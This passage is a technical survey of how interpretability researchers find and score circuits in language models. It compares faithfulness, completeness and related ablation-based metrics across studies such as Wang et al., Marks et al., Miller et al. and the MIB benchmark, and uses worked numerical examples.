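*Have Faith in Faithfulness* shows that a circuit can overlap heavily with one found by hand and still be unfaithful. The paper examined *edge attribution patching*, a fast method that uses gradients to estimate how much each edge matters. Earlier researchers had trusted the method because its circuits shared many nodes with hand-found ones. But the smallest of its circuits to contain 90 per cent of the nodes in the hand-found indirect-object circuit had a faithfulness of 0, meaning it did no better than the full model on corrupted prompts.

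Repeated runs often produce circuits with quite different edges. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) drew 100 random samples from the same set of prompts, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit with each sample. The index for pairs of circuits averaged 0.56 over three models and three tasks. The circuits differ partly because an edge's importance varies from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was often about half its mean, and with the fast gradient estimate it was often larger than the mean.

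Changing the method's settings had an even larger effect. In one task, a model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. In a version of Llama with 1 billion parameters, changing two settings produced circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three edges (an index of 0.086). Both circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about 20 per cent of prompts, so they were about equally accurate, though neither was very good.

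The lowest index in the same comparison, 0.071 on the indirect-object task, is weaker evidence because every circuit for that task disagreed with the full model on 69 to 82 per cent of prompts. The low overlap may only show that the method failed in several ways.

### Different edges, same copying

Makou and colleagues tested whether different circuits for a task do different things. They used a copying task in which a model reads a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and should continue with "D". The rule is the same whether the words are common or rare. They divided words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. For each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they searched for three circuits per condition, which gave 75 circuits in all.

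Their search method, *ACDC*, goes through the edges one at a time and removes each edge whose ablation barely changes the model's output. The circuits it found for different bands had different edges, which might suggest that the models handle common and rare words differently. But repeated searches within one band differed almost as much:

| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Transfer efficiency (%) |
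|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92.6 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97.0 |

*Transfer efficiency* measures whether the edges found for only one condition help specifically with that condition. Makou and colleagues began with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges found for only one, and measured the gain in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own condition and by almost as much, 73 points, on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point.

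A search therefore seems to pick one of several workable sets of edges. In the larger models, the edges varied a lot between searches, but when Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on data from another search in the same band, its accuracy hardly changed. The circuits did overlap, and in the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover almost all of a circuit's accuracy.

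They also ran a test that didn't rely on circuits. They copied a model's activity at the last word from one prompt to another and checked whether the output changed to match. In the four larger models, the output matched at least 94 per cent of the time, whether the prompts came from the same band or from different ones.

A method that always reported interchangeable circuits would also pass all these tests. As a positive control, Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task with two rules. Given one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt; given another, it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and using the table depended on MLPs. The same search and comparison detected this difference. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79, while circuits for different rules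 had an index of 0.21, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

The control is persuasive but artificial, so it doesn't show that the method would detect two mechanisms that developed naturally in a large model. ACDC also keeps or removes an edge at every position in the text at once, so it would miss two bands using the same edge at different positions. "Interchangeable" is also too strong for some of the complete circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on the two rarer bands scored 92 per cent on the two more common bands, but circuits found on the more common bands scored only 72 per cent on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

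A smaller study of subject–verb agreement also found different edges with high transfer (94 to 99 per cent), but it mostly did not find the same imbalance between rare and common words. Both studies used only Pythia models.

### Edges that nobody selected

Makou and colleagues also found that a circuit's score can depend heavily on which edges the evaluation keeps. Suppose a head sends its output to three later components, and the search selects only one of those three edges. An *edge-level* evaluation keeps the selected edge and ablates the other two, while a *source-level* evaluation keeps all three because the head is the source of at least one selected edge.

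Makou and colleagues compared edge-level and source-level accuracy on the edges common to all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, these edges had an accuracy of about 12 per cent at edge level and about 97 per cent at source level, a gap of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the gap was 22 points. They describe this as inflation of circuit accuracy in general, but they measured it on the shared edges, not on complete circuits. Complete circuits already scored around 90 per cent at edge level in the four larger models, so their scores had much less room to rise.

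A source-level score tests whether a set of components is enough to do the task, while an edge-level score tests whether a set of connections is enough. It is therefore a mistake to use a source-level score as evidence for particular connections. According to Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies evaluate at the level of components, but *Have Faith in Faithfulness* ablates every edge outside the circuit. Treating accuracy figures from both kinds of study as the same measurement would be a jingle error.

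### Does a circuit have to be unique?

Perhaps it doesn't matter that a task has several circuits. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view that an explanation only has to help people predict or control the model. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

Gao and colleagues give a good example of a useful prediction. One of their circuits determines how to close nested lists by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the model should fail on long lists. The model did fail on them, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. That prediction would be just as useful if the same model contained another valid circuit.

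Some claims about circuits also don't require uniqueness. He et al. point out that "some set of at most three heads is enough" needs only one example. They tested 223 claims of this kind in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and confirmed 220 of them with a statistical guarantee against error. Confirming that no smaller set is enough takes much more computation, because it requires ruling out every smaller set. Ruling out all pairs of heads in a model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions.

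A narrow enough definition can produce a unique circuit. He et al. tested five versions of GPT-2 small that differed only in their random training seed. In each version, exactly one pair of heads was enough for the indirect-object task at the 90 per cent threshold. At 95 per cent, some versions needed two heads and others three, although all were almost equally accurate at the task. So even when the smallest set is unique, it depends on the threshold the researcher chooses.

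The pragmatic view works less well for claims that something is absent. If a circuit for approving loans doesn't use an applicant's sex, another route through the model still might. Researchers have also found backup heads that contribute more when someone ablates the main ones. A valid circuit shows that one route can produce the behaviour, but an auditor may need to know that no other route can.

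### When two explanations are equivalent

Sun and Toneva try to avoid choosing among circuits by comparing all possible implementations of each explanation. They call two explanations equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Under this definition, two models can share an algorithm even if their circuits look different, and the resulting test doesn't require writing the algorithm down.

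To compare GPT-2 with Pythia, for instance, the test makes a variant of GPT-2 by altering components outside its circuit for the task. It then checks whether the variant's internal activity is closer to that of the original GPT-2 or Pythia, and repeats this with the models' roles reversed. If both models use the same algorithm, each variant should be equally likely to be closer to either one. The resulting score, *congruity*, is 1 when the comparisons split evenly and 0 when every variant is closer to its own original.

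Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks built by hand to check whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list, and two used counting. Different sorting algorithms had an average congruity of 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms.

On the indirect-object task, average congruity was 0.73 within one model family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit across sizes of GPT-2 and a different one across sizes of Pythia. Sun and Toneva conclude that a researcher could study the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and apply the explanation to the 2.8-billion-parameter version.

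The agreement is encouraging, but models in one family also share training data and design, either of which could make their internal activity similar for reasons unrelated to this task. A more convincing test would include models from different families that use the same algorithm, or models from one family that use different algorithms. The method also requires researchers to find a circuit first, because it creates variants by altering only the components outside that circuit. If a model has several valid circuits, which components are outside depends on which circuit the researchers found.

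## What does completeness mean, and which measures are the same under other names?

An auditor who must rule out any other route to a model's decision needs an explanation that is complete in the everyday sense. Researchers have given "completeness" several technical meanings, and a circuit can meet some of them while leaving out an entire backup route.

### Scores that add up to the output

In work on attributions, completeness is a bookkeeping rule. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare an input $x$ with a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image. An attribution is complete if its scores $a_i$ add up to the difference in the network's output $f$:

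$$\sum_i a_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Their method, *integrated gradients*, satisfies the rule because it adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Using only the gradient at the input can break it. Suppose a network has one input, and its output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises by 1, but the gradient at 2 is 0, so the input gets no credit.

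Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions. For example, a network might output the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to the first input, while a method based on Shapley values attributes one half to each. Both attributions are complete, and so is one that gives the inputs 7 and −6. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer their own method for other reasons, but concede that the choice between the first two answers seems "somewhat subjective".

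Completeness is also called *efficiency* in the economics of cost sharing, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) points out, so treating the two as separate virtues of a method would be a jangle error. *Soft Local Completeness* (Haddad, 2025) calls the usual rule *global* and adds a looser *local* version, in which the scores within each region of an image should reflect the model's response to that region. The local version is closer to infidelity, which also compares predicted effects with actual ones.

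### Removing the same parts from the circuit and the model

Circuit researchers mean something quite different by completeness. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the 26-head circuit for identifying indirect objects, proposed three criteria that later work has adapted. Let $F(S)$ be the average logit difference when the model runs with everything outside the set $S$ ablated. The full model is $M$, the circuit is $C$, and $\setminus$ means "without".

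- *Faithfulness*: $\lvert F(M) - F(C) \rvert$ should be small.
- *Completeness*: $\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \rvert$ should be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit.
- *Minimality*: for every part $v$ of the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other circuit parts for which $\lvert F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K) \rvert$ is large.

(The paper's main text misprints the minimality formula, but one of its captions has the version given here.)

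A circuit is complete if it still matches the model after the same components are ablated in both. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because backup heads took over. A circuit without those backups would have failed under the same ablation while the model kept working. Minimality also accounts for backups. Removing a head may have little effect while its backup is present, so the head counts as necessary if removing it matters once some other components have been removed.

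The circuit did well on faithfulness, achieving 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference (it fell 0.46 short of 3.56). Completeness was harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The circuit and model stayed close when Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But when they built up the removed set $K$ one node at a time to make the gap as large as possible, they found gaps of up to 3.09, a bad result given that the full model's logit difference was only 3.56.

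They also tested a smaller circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit, but removing whole classes of heads easily showed that it was incomplete. The step-by-step search found similarly large gaps in both circuits. The sets with the largest gaps usually mixed heads from several classes, so it isn't clear what the larger circuit is missing.

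A circuit can count as incomplete because it contains something harmful rather than because something is missing. Niels and Iván, in a critique of the three criteria on the forum LessWrong, note that completeness includes faithfulness as a special case, since $K$ can be empty. In their example, part A does a task perfectly, and two other parts always output −1 and +1, which cancel. A circuit of A and the +1 part gives wrong answers, so it is unfaithful and therefore incomplete. Deleting the +1 part makes it complete.

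### Removing the whole circuit

Marks and colleagues use a much cheaper test in their work on sparse feature circuits. They first put faithfulness on a scale where 0 is the score with everything ablated, $F(\varnothing)$, and 1 is the full model's score:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

They then measure completeness as the faithfulness of everything *outside* the circuit:

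$$\text{completeness}(C) = \frac{F(M \setminus C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

The best completeness score is 0, which means that the rest of the model can't do the task without the circuit. In their experiments, removing a few learned features destroyed performance on matching verbs to subjects, while the same effect took removing hundreds of neurons in one model and thousands in another. They ignored the first third of each circuit when scoring it, because early parts respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words from the sentences used to find the circuit.

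This test is one case of Wang's condition. If $K$ is the whole circuit, then $C \setminus K$ is empty and the condition requires $\lvert F(\varnothing) - F(M \setminus C) \rvert$ to be small. Dividing by $F(M) - F(\varnothing)$ gives the size of Marks's completeness score. If $K$ is empty, the same division gives the distance between Marks's faithfulness score and 1. So, given the same task score and ablation, Marks's two scores cover only the cases where all or none of the circuit is removed, not the subsets in between.

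A small example shows what can go wrong there. Suppose a model has three parts, each of which supplies 1 normally and 0 when ablated, and

$$\text{output} = 4 \times B \times \max(A, D)$$

B is essential, and A and D can stand in for each other. Someone proposes the circuit {A, B}.

| Parts removed | Circuit's output | Model's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
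| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit gets a perfect score on Marks's test, with a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. But it fails Wang's test, because the model still works when A is removed and the circuit doesn't. Removing the whole circuit doesn't reveal the backup, D, because D has no effect without B.

The test does catch backups that work independently. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model contains two identical, separate routes to the answer. A circuit with only one route gets a completeness score of 1, the worst possible, because the other route still works. Niels and Iván describe a case in between, where one part contributes half of the score and either of two others can supply the rest. A circuit that omits one of those two gets a completeness score of 0.5.

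Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, say that researchers have "redefined" completeness as a large loss of performance when the circuit is removed, because testing a small sample of subsets can be unreliable. The concern is fair, since Wang's random subsets missed the large gaps that the targeted search found. Removing the whole circuit avoids sampling, but it tests less. Chen and colleagues describe completeness as including all the important paths that affect the output, and {A, B} passes the removal test even though it lacks one of those paths.

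They do explain well why faithfulness and the removal test favour different circuits. They break a circuit into three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER sums them. The smallest circuit that keeps a behaviour must include every input to an AND gate but only one input to an OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour must include every input to an OR gate but only one input to an AND gate. Both circuits must include every input to an ADDER.

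For simplicity, their analysis assumes that each gate feeds the output directly. But in the three-part example, the OR gate joining A and D feeds an AND gate with B, so removing B alone turns off the output. The circuit {B} therefore has a perfect completeness score and a faithfulness of 0.

### How much of the graph consists of features

Anthropic's attribution graphs come with a completeness score that involves no ablation. The graphs include *error nodes* for whatever the replacement model's learned features fail to reproduce. The score is the share of the nodes' inputs that doesn't come from errors, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more:

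$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t w_t \sum_{s \,\notin\, \text{errors}} A_{ts}}{\sum_t w_t}$$

Here $A_{ts}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$, and $w_t$ is node $t$'s influence on the output. This score is closer to an accounting measure than to Wang's condition. A high score means that features account for most of what the graph traces, but the original model may still have backups that were inactive on that prompt.

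A related measure, the *replacement score*, is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through any errors. It can differ a lot from completeness. In a chain of three steps where each node gets 80 per cent of its input from the step before and the rest from errors, completeness is 0.8 but the replacement score is $0.8^3$, or about 0.51. On one prompt, Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder and a simpler layer-by-layer version had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but very different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37).

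Completeness also depends on how much of the graph a researcher keeps, because Anthropic counts pruned nodes as errors. In one example, pruning a graph from 236 nodes to 27 lowered its score from 0.87 to 0.58. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring learned features, counts only features that belong to a group, according to the glossary in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025). A Neuronpedia score for a hand-picked part of a graph therefore can't be compared with Anthropic's score for a whole graph.

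### One test, several names

Marks and colleagues test completeness by removing the explanation and measuring what remains. Some other researchers use the word for nearly the opposite, to mean that the explanation is enough on its own. *GCExplainer* (2021), a method for finding concepts in graph neural networks, has a completeness score that measures whether the concepts are sufficient for explanation. A catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, a German AI research centre, links completeness to whether someone can predict the outcome from the explanation alone.

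Most of the measures in this part of the literature are based on those two questions, though their names vary. In the table, $S$ is whatever the explanation selects, whether words, attention heads or features.

| What happens to $S$ | Name | Formula | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only $S$ stays | Sufficiency (DeYoung and colleagues) | $F(M) - F(S)$ | Low |
| Only $S$ stays | Faithfulness (Wang and colleagues) | $\lvert F(M) - F(S) \rvert$ | 0 |
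| Only $S$ stays | Recovered performance | $F(S) / F(M)$ | 1 |
| Only $S$ stays | Faithfulness (Marks and colleagues) | $\dfrac{F(S) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$ | 1 |
| $S$ goes | Comprehensiveness (DeYoung and colleagues) | $F(M) - F(M \setminus S)$ | High |
| $S$ goes | Necessity of the whole selection | Usually $F(M) - F(M \setminus S)$ | High |
| $S$ goes | Completeness (Marks and colleagues) | $\dfrac{F(M \setminus S) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$ | 0 |
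| $S$ goes | Completeness (Chen and colleagues) | Distance between the outputs of $M \setminus S$ and $M$ | High |

Comprehensiveness and Marks's completeness contain the same information if everything else matches:

$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{\text{comprehensiveness}}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

For a fixed model and dataset, the denominator is constant, so the two scores rank explanations identically. A correlation of −1 between them would follow from the algebra, so it would not be evidence of convergent validity.

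In practice, many things have to match before two measures count as the same. Most obviously, $S$ must contain the same kind of part in both, so a score for a rationale can't be equated with a score for a circuit.

A circuit's score also depends on which parts of the model are never ablated. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running in every experiment, so their 87 per cent is the score of 26 attention heads plus every MLP in the model. Without the MLPs after the first layer, the model can't do the task at all. The same score from a study that ablated the MLPs outside its circuit would be a stronger result.

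The replacement values and the measure of output must also match. Chen and colleagues measure distance partly with *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities of all possible next words. A damaged model that confidently gives a new wrong answer is far from the full model on this measure, but not necessarily close to a fully ablated one. The loss from removing the circuit and the performance left over always add up to the same total with a single task score such as the logit difference, but not necessarily with KL divergence.

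The zero point also affects the score, though it is easier to overlook. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, a circuit answers 70 per cent, and the fully ablated model guesses and gets 50 per cent. The circuit recovers 78 per cent of the model's performance by simple division (0.7/0.9), but only 50 per cent on Marks's scale, which first subtracts the ablated model's score from both (0.2/0.4). Wang's figure of 87 per cent comes from simple division, and would be the same on Marks's scale only if the fully ablated model had a logit difference of 0. That is plausible when neither name has an advantage, but it would need checking.

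Finally, the measures must average and divide in the same order. For example, a model might score 10 and 1 on two prompts, and 0 on both when fully ablated. One circuit scores 9 and 0 on these prompts, and another scores 5 and 1. Averaging the scores before dividing by the model's average gives 82 per cent for the first circuit and 55 per cent for the second. Dividing on each prompt and then averaging gives 45 and 75 per cent, so the second circuit ranks higher instead.

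"Necessity" is also ambiguous, because it can apply to a set or to each of its members. In the three-part example, {A, B} is necessary as a set, but A alone isn't, since D takes over. Researchers who test parts one at a time will miss both A and D. Chen and colleagues make the same point about discovery methods that rank connections by a gradient estimate of each one's effect. When these methods work by damaging an intact model, they can't find any of an OR gate's inputs.

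### Sixteen circuits in a sparse transformer

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) gives evidence on how often the two tests disagree outside invented examples. It trains a five-layer language model on short children's stories and allows only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's MLP to be active at a time. This pushes each neuron to specialise, which makes circuits easier to read. For each of 16 prompts, such as "She brushed her hair and looked in the", the paper searches for the neurons responsible for the predicted next word.

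They computed two scores, each dividing the probability of that word after ablation by the full model's probability. Faithfulness uses the probability when every neuron outside the circuit is set to zero, and completeness uses the probability when the circuit's own neurons are set to zero. These scores are similar to Marks's, but without the adjustment for the fully ablated model, and with attention left running throughout. A circuit passed if its faithfulness was at least 0.95 and its completeness at most 0.2.

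With 20 neurons per circuit, 14 of the 16 circuits reached the faithfulness threshold, but only 11 reached the completeness threshold. In the per-prompt results, ten circuits passed both tests, four passed only faithfulness, one passed only completeness and one failed both. The faithfulness threshold is stricter, since it allows a shortfall of 5 per cent, while the completeness threshold allows 20 per cent of the probability to remain. If completeness also had to be within 5 per cent of its ideal, only four circuits would pass.

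Faithfulness and completeness conflict most clearly on the hairbrush prompt, which the full model completes with "mirror" at a probability of 99.9 per cent. Three neurons were enough for a faithfulness of 0.961. But with those three neurons removed, the model still gave "mirror" about 90 per cent of its original probability, and even a 50-neuron circuit didn't reach the completeness threshold. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such cases to redundant pathways that support the same word. A search for the smallest faithful circuit stops once it finds one adequate pathway, so the model can still use the others to predict the word when the circuit is removed.

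This kind of redundancy can arise without a dedicated backup. The three neurons and the rest of the network may add their evidence together, with either being enough to make "mirror" the likely word. Removing the three neurons cut the odds in favour of "mirror" from roughly 1,000 to 1 to roughly 9 to 1, but the probability fell only from about 99.9 to 90 per cent. In Chen's terms, an ADDER would look like an OR gate when either input is enough on its own. A score based on the logit difference would help to tell the two apart.

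Some prompts showed the reverse pattern. For "The baby dropped her toy and started to", removing three neurons was enough to push the probability of "cry" below the completeness threshold, but the circuit needed 15 neurons to reach the faithfulness threshold. An AND gate would produce this pattern, because losing any one input stops the behaviour and restoring it takes all of them. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that faithfulness levels off sooner than completeness as circuits grow, but this describes the hard cases better than the typical one. Nine of the 16 prompts needed fewer neurons to reach the completeness threshold than the faithfulness threshold, six needed more, and one needed the same number for both.

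To calculate these two scores, Korznikov and colleagues removed either everything outside a circuit or the whole circuit, but no other subsets. So a circuit that passed both tests could still, like {A, B}, have a backup outside it that depends on a neuron inside it.

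## Do circuit faithfulness scores agree?

Wang and colleagues measured the faithfulness of their 26-head circuit for identifying indirect objects at 87 per cent. This required choosing what to ablate, what to replace it with, which output to measure and how to average over prompts. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that other reasonable choices would have changed the score a lot.

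They compared seven earlier studies of language models and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. A procedure involves six choices:

- *Size of the parts*: layers, attention heads and MLPs, single neurons, or learned features.
- *Type of part*: a component's whole output, its connection to one later component, or an entire path from input to output.
- *Replacement*: zeros, an average, activity from another prompt, or random noise.
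- *Position*: every word in the prompt, or only the positions that the circuit specifies.
- *Direction*: damaging a run on the original prompt, or repairing a run on a corrupted one.
- *Set*: the circuit itself, or everything outside it.

Two tests that seem to measure the same thing can differ in difficulty depending on which prompt the model runs on. Suppose the right answer to the original prompt is "Mary", and the corrupted prompt contains other names. In one test, a researcher runs the model on the original prompt and replaces all activity outside the circuit with activity from the corrupted prompt, so information about Mary reaches the output only through the circuit. In the other, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and copies in the circuit's activity from the original. The circuit does well in both tests if the model answers "Mary", but the second is easier to pass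 because the copied information can also travel through connections outside the circuit.

### Three circuits retested

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections, but they tested it by ablating whole heads, which leaves some connections outside the circuit working. Miller and colleagues instead ablated every connection outside the circuit, at the word positions the circuit specifies. The median score rose well above 100 per cent, so the isolated circuit typically preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. In Makou and colleagues' copying task, however, testing connections lowered the scores, so there is no standard way to convert one kind of score into the other.

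Resampling also gave lower indirect-object scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only when ablating whole heads. Ablating at every word position lowered the score too. Using more prompts to compute the average in mean ablation raised it. The circuit also did better on sentences that begin "John and Mary" than on those that begin "Mary and John", when the answer to both is "Mary".

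The scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can match the model on average while doing far better or worse than the model on individual prompts.

The faithfulness scores of the other two circuits were no more stable. One of these circuits, in a small model with no MLPs, predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. In edge-level tests, it appeared much more faithful under mean ablation than under resampling. It also scored poorly when Miller and colleagues restricted it to the word positions its discoverers had specified, which suggests that important parts of its computation happen at other positions in the prompt.

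The remaining circuit retrieves whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Its accuracy under resampling was 0 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The replacement activity always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so it pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer. Miller and colleagues don't treat this as a refutation, because the original study was meant to find where the model retrieves the sport, not the full circuit.

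Some of these disagreements arise without anyone making a mistake. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny network compiled from a known program. At each position, the network reports the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections matters only because it carries each character's position. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit has to include the connection. Resampling takes the value from another text, where the fifth character is still in fifth place, so the information is unchanged and the circuit can leave the connection out.

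Three automatic search methods had seemed to fail on this network, but they searched by resampling, while the researchers testing them had used zero ablation to work out the "true" circuit. When Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit by resampling and had all three methods score connections, all three recovered it perfectly. Which circuit is correct depends on whether the task includes keeping track of position. Similarly, on the indirect-object task, a circuit tested by zero ablation must include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, but a circuit tested by mean ablation doesn't need to.

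That defence doesn't apply when a score changes with the number of prompts used to compute an average. Researchers don't use more prompts to ask a different question about the circuit, so this variation is an ordinary measurement problem.

### Reading the output

Researchers also have to choose which output to compare. Three common choices are the logit difference, accuracy and KL divergence. If the full model gives a possible next word $w$ the probability $p(w)$ and the circuit gives it $q(w)$, the KL divergence is

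$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w)\,\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

The divergence is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it has no upper limit. Because each term is multiplied by $p(w)$, the divergence grows most when the circuit gives too little probability to words that have high probability under the full model.

In an invented example, a model can continue a sentence with only three words, and the right answer is "Mary":

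| | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | Logit difference | KL divergence from the model | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0 | Mary |
| Circuit A | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.45 | the |
| Circuit B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.02 | Mary |
| Circuit C | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.58 | 0.96 | Mary |

Circuit A reproduces the logit difference exactly, because "Mary" is still twice as likely as "John", but it would continue the sentence with "the". Circuit B has by far the lowest KL divergence from the model, but it keeps only about a third of the logit difference. B and C have the same accuracy, although C is much more confident than the model.

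### Scores above 1

Marks and colleagues use a scale where 0 is the fully ablated model and 1 is the full model. On that scale, circuit C would have a faithfulness of about 6.6 if the fully ablated model had no preference between the names. A circuit can score higher than the full model because some of the model's components make the right answer less likely, and the circuit can leave them out. If some heads add 5 to the logit difference and others subtract 3, the full model's logit difference is 2. A circuit with only the helpful heads has a logit difference of 5, so it scores 2.5.

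A ratio can also become very large when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. If that difference is 0.01 on a prompt and the circuit's is 2, the circuit scores 20,000 per cent. Prompts like this could explain the extreme outliers in the indirect-object results. They also make the score depend on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before dividing, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they divided for each prompt and then averaged.

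A score of 2.5 is good if the circuit is meant to identify the parts of the model that help with a task. But if it is meant to show what the model does, 2.5 is as far off as −0.5, since the full model scores 1.

### One word split into two measures

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, found that researchers were using "faithfulness" for both of these goals, and that some studies mixed them. They might search for every component with a strong effect, helpful or harmful, and then use a score that rewards only good performance. The benchmark therefore replaces faithfulness with two measures. Let $f(C_k)$ be the faithfulness, on Marks and colleagues' scale, of a circuit with a proportion $k$ of the model's edges. The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) and the *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) are

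$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

CPR measures how well circuits perform, so higher is better, while CMD measures how far they differ from the model in either direction, so 0 is best. Both average over circuits of many sizes, so a search method can't score well just through a lucky choice of size. The benchmark tests ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model to all of it, and estimates both averages from the results.

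If no circuit scores above 1, then CMD is 1 − CPR, and the two measures rank search methods identically. They can disagree only when some circuits score higher than the full model, which happens often. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. The highest CPR was 3.20, for circuits from the language model Gemma 2 on the indirect-object task. Averaged over all sizes, those circuits preferred the right name about three times as strongly as the full model did.

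The two measures had different winners. A method that combines the edge scores of several other methods did best on CPR, while one that discards edges with inconsistent effects did especially well on CMD. The second of these had one striking exception, on multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. The table gives the results for the model Llama 3.1, and "EAP" stands for edge attribution patching:

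| Search method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| EAP with resampling | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| EAP with integrated gradients over inputs | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| EAP with integrated gradients over activations | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Discarding inconsistent edges | 1.22 | 0.45 |

The method at the bottom of the table is the best of the five on CPR and the worst on CMD, but the two columns can't describe the same circuits. CPR is the average of a set of scores and CMD is their average distance from 1, so for the same circuits, CMD can't be smaller than the distance between CPR and 1. EAP with mean ablation has a CPR of 0.13, so its CMD would have to be at least 0.87, but the table lists 0.16. Most likely, the benchmark builds separate circuits for each measure, choosing edges with the most positive effects for CPR and edges with the largest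 effects in either direction for CMD. That is a sensible way to compare search methods, but it means the leaderboard can't show how much the two measures disagree about any one circuit.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD penalises methods for correctly identifying harmful components, because including those components in a circuit lowers its performance and raises CMD. The paper therefore puts its CMD results in an appendix. By contrast, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses CMD for its comparison on the benchmark.

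The objection is correct that a small circuit can contain important components and still get a bad CMD. But a circuit that has the harmful components without the helpful ones they normally offset doesn't behave like the model, and CMD is meant to detect that. How well a method finds important components is also worth measuring, but it is a different property from how closely a circuit resembles the model.

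The benchmark also has a check that doesn't involve ablating circuits. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known circuit for the indirect-object task, then measured how well each method ranked the true edges above the others. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the competition results, EAP with integrated gradients over inputs had the highest or joint highest CPR of the EAP methods in ten of 11 combinations of model and task. But it scored lowest of them on the known circuit, at 0.71 against 0.73 to 0.81 for the others. This is a reason not to treat a high CPR as evidence that a method has found the right edges, though a result from one artificial model doesn't show that a high CPR is a bad sign.

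### Choosing between circuits of equal size

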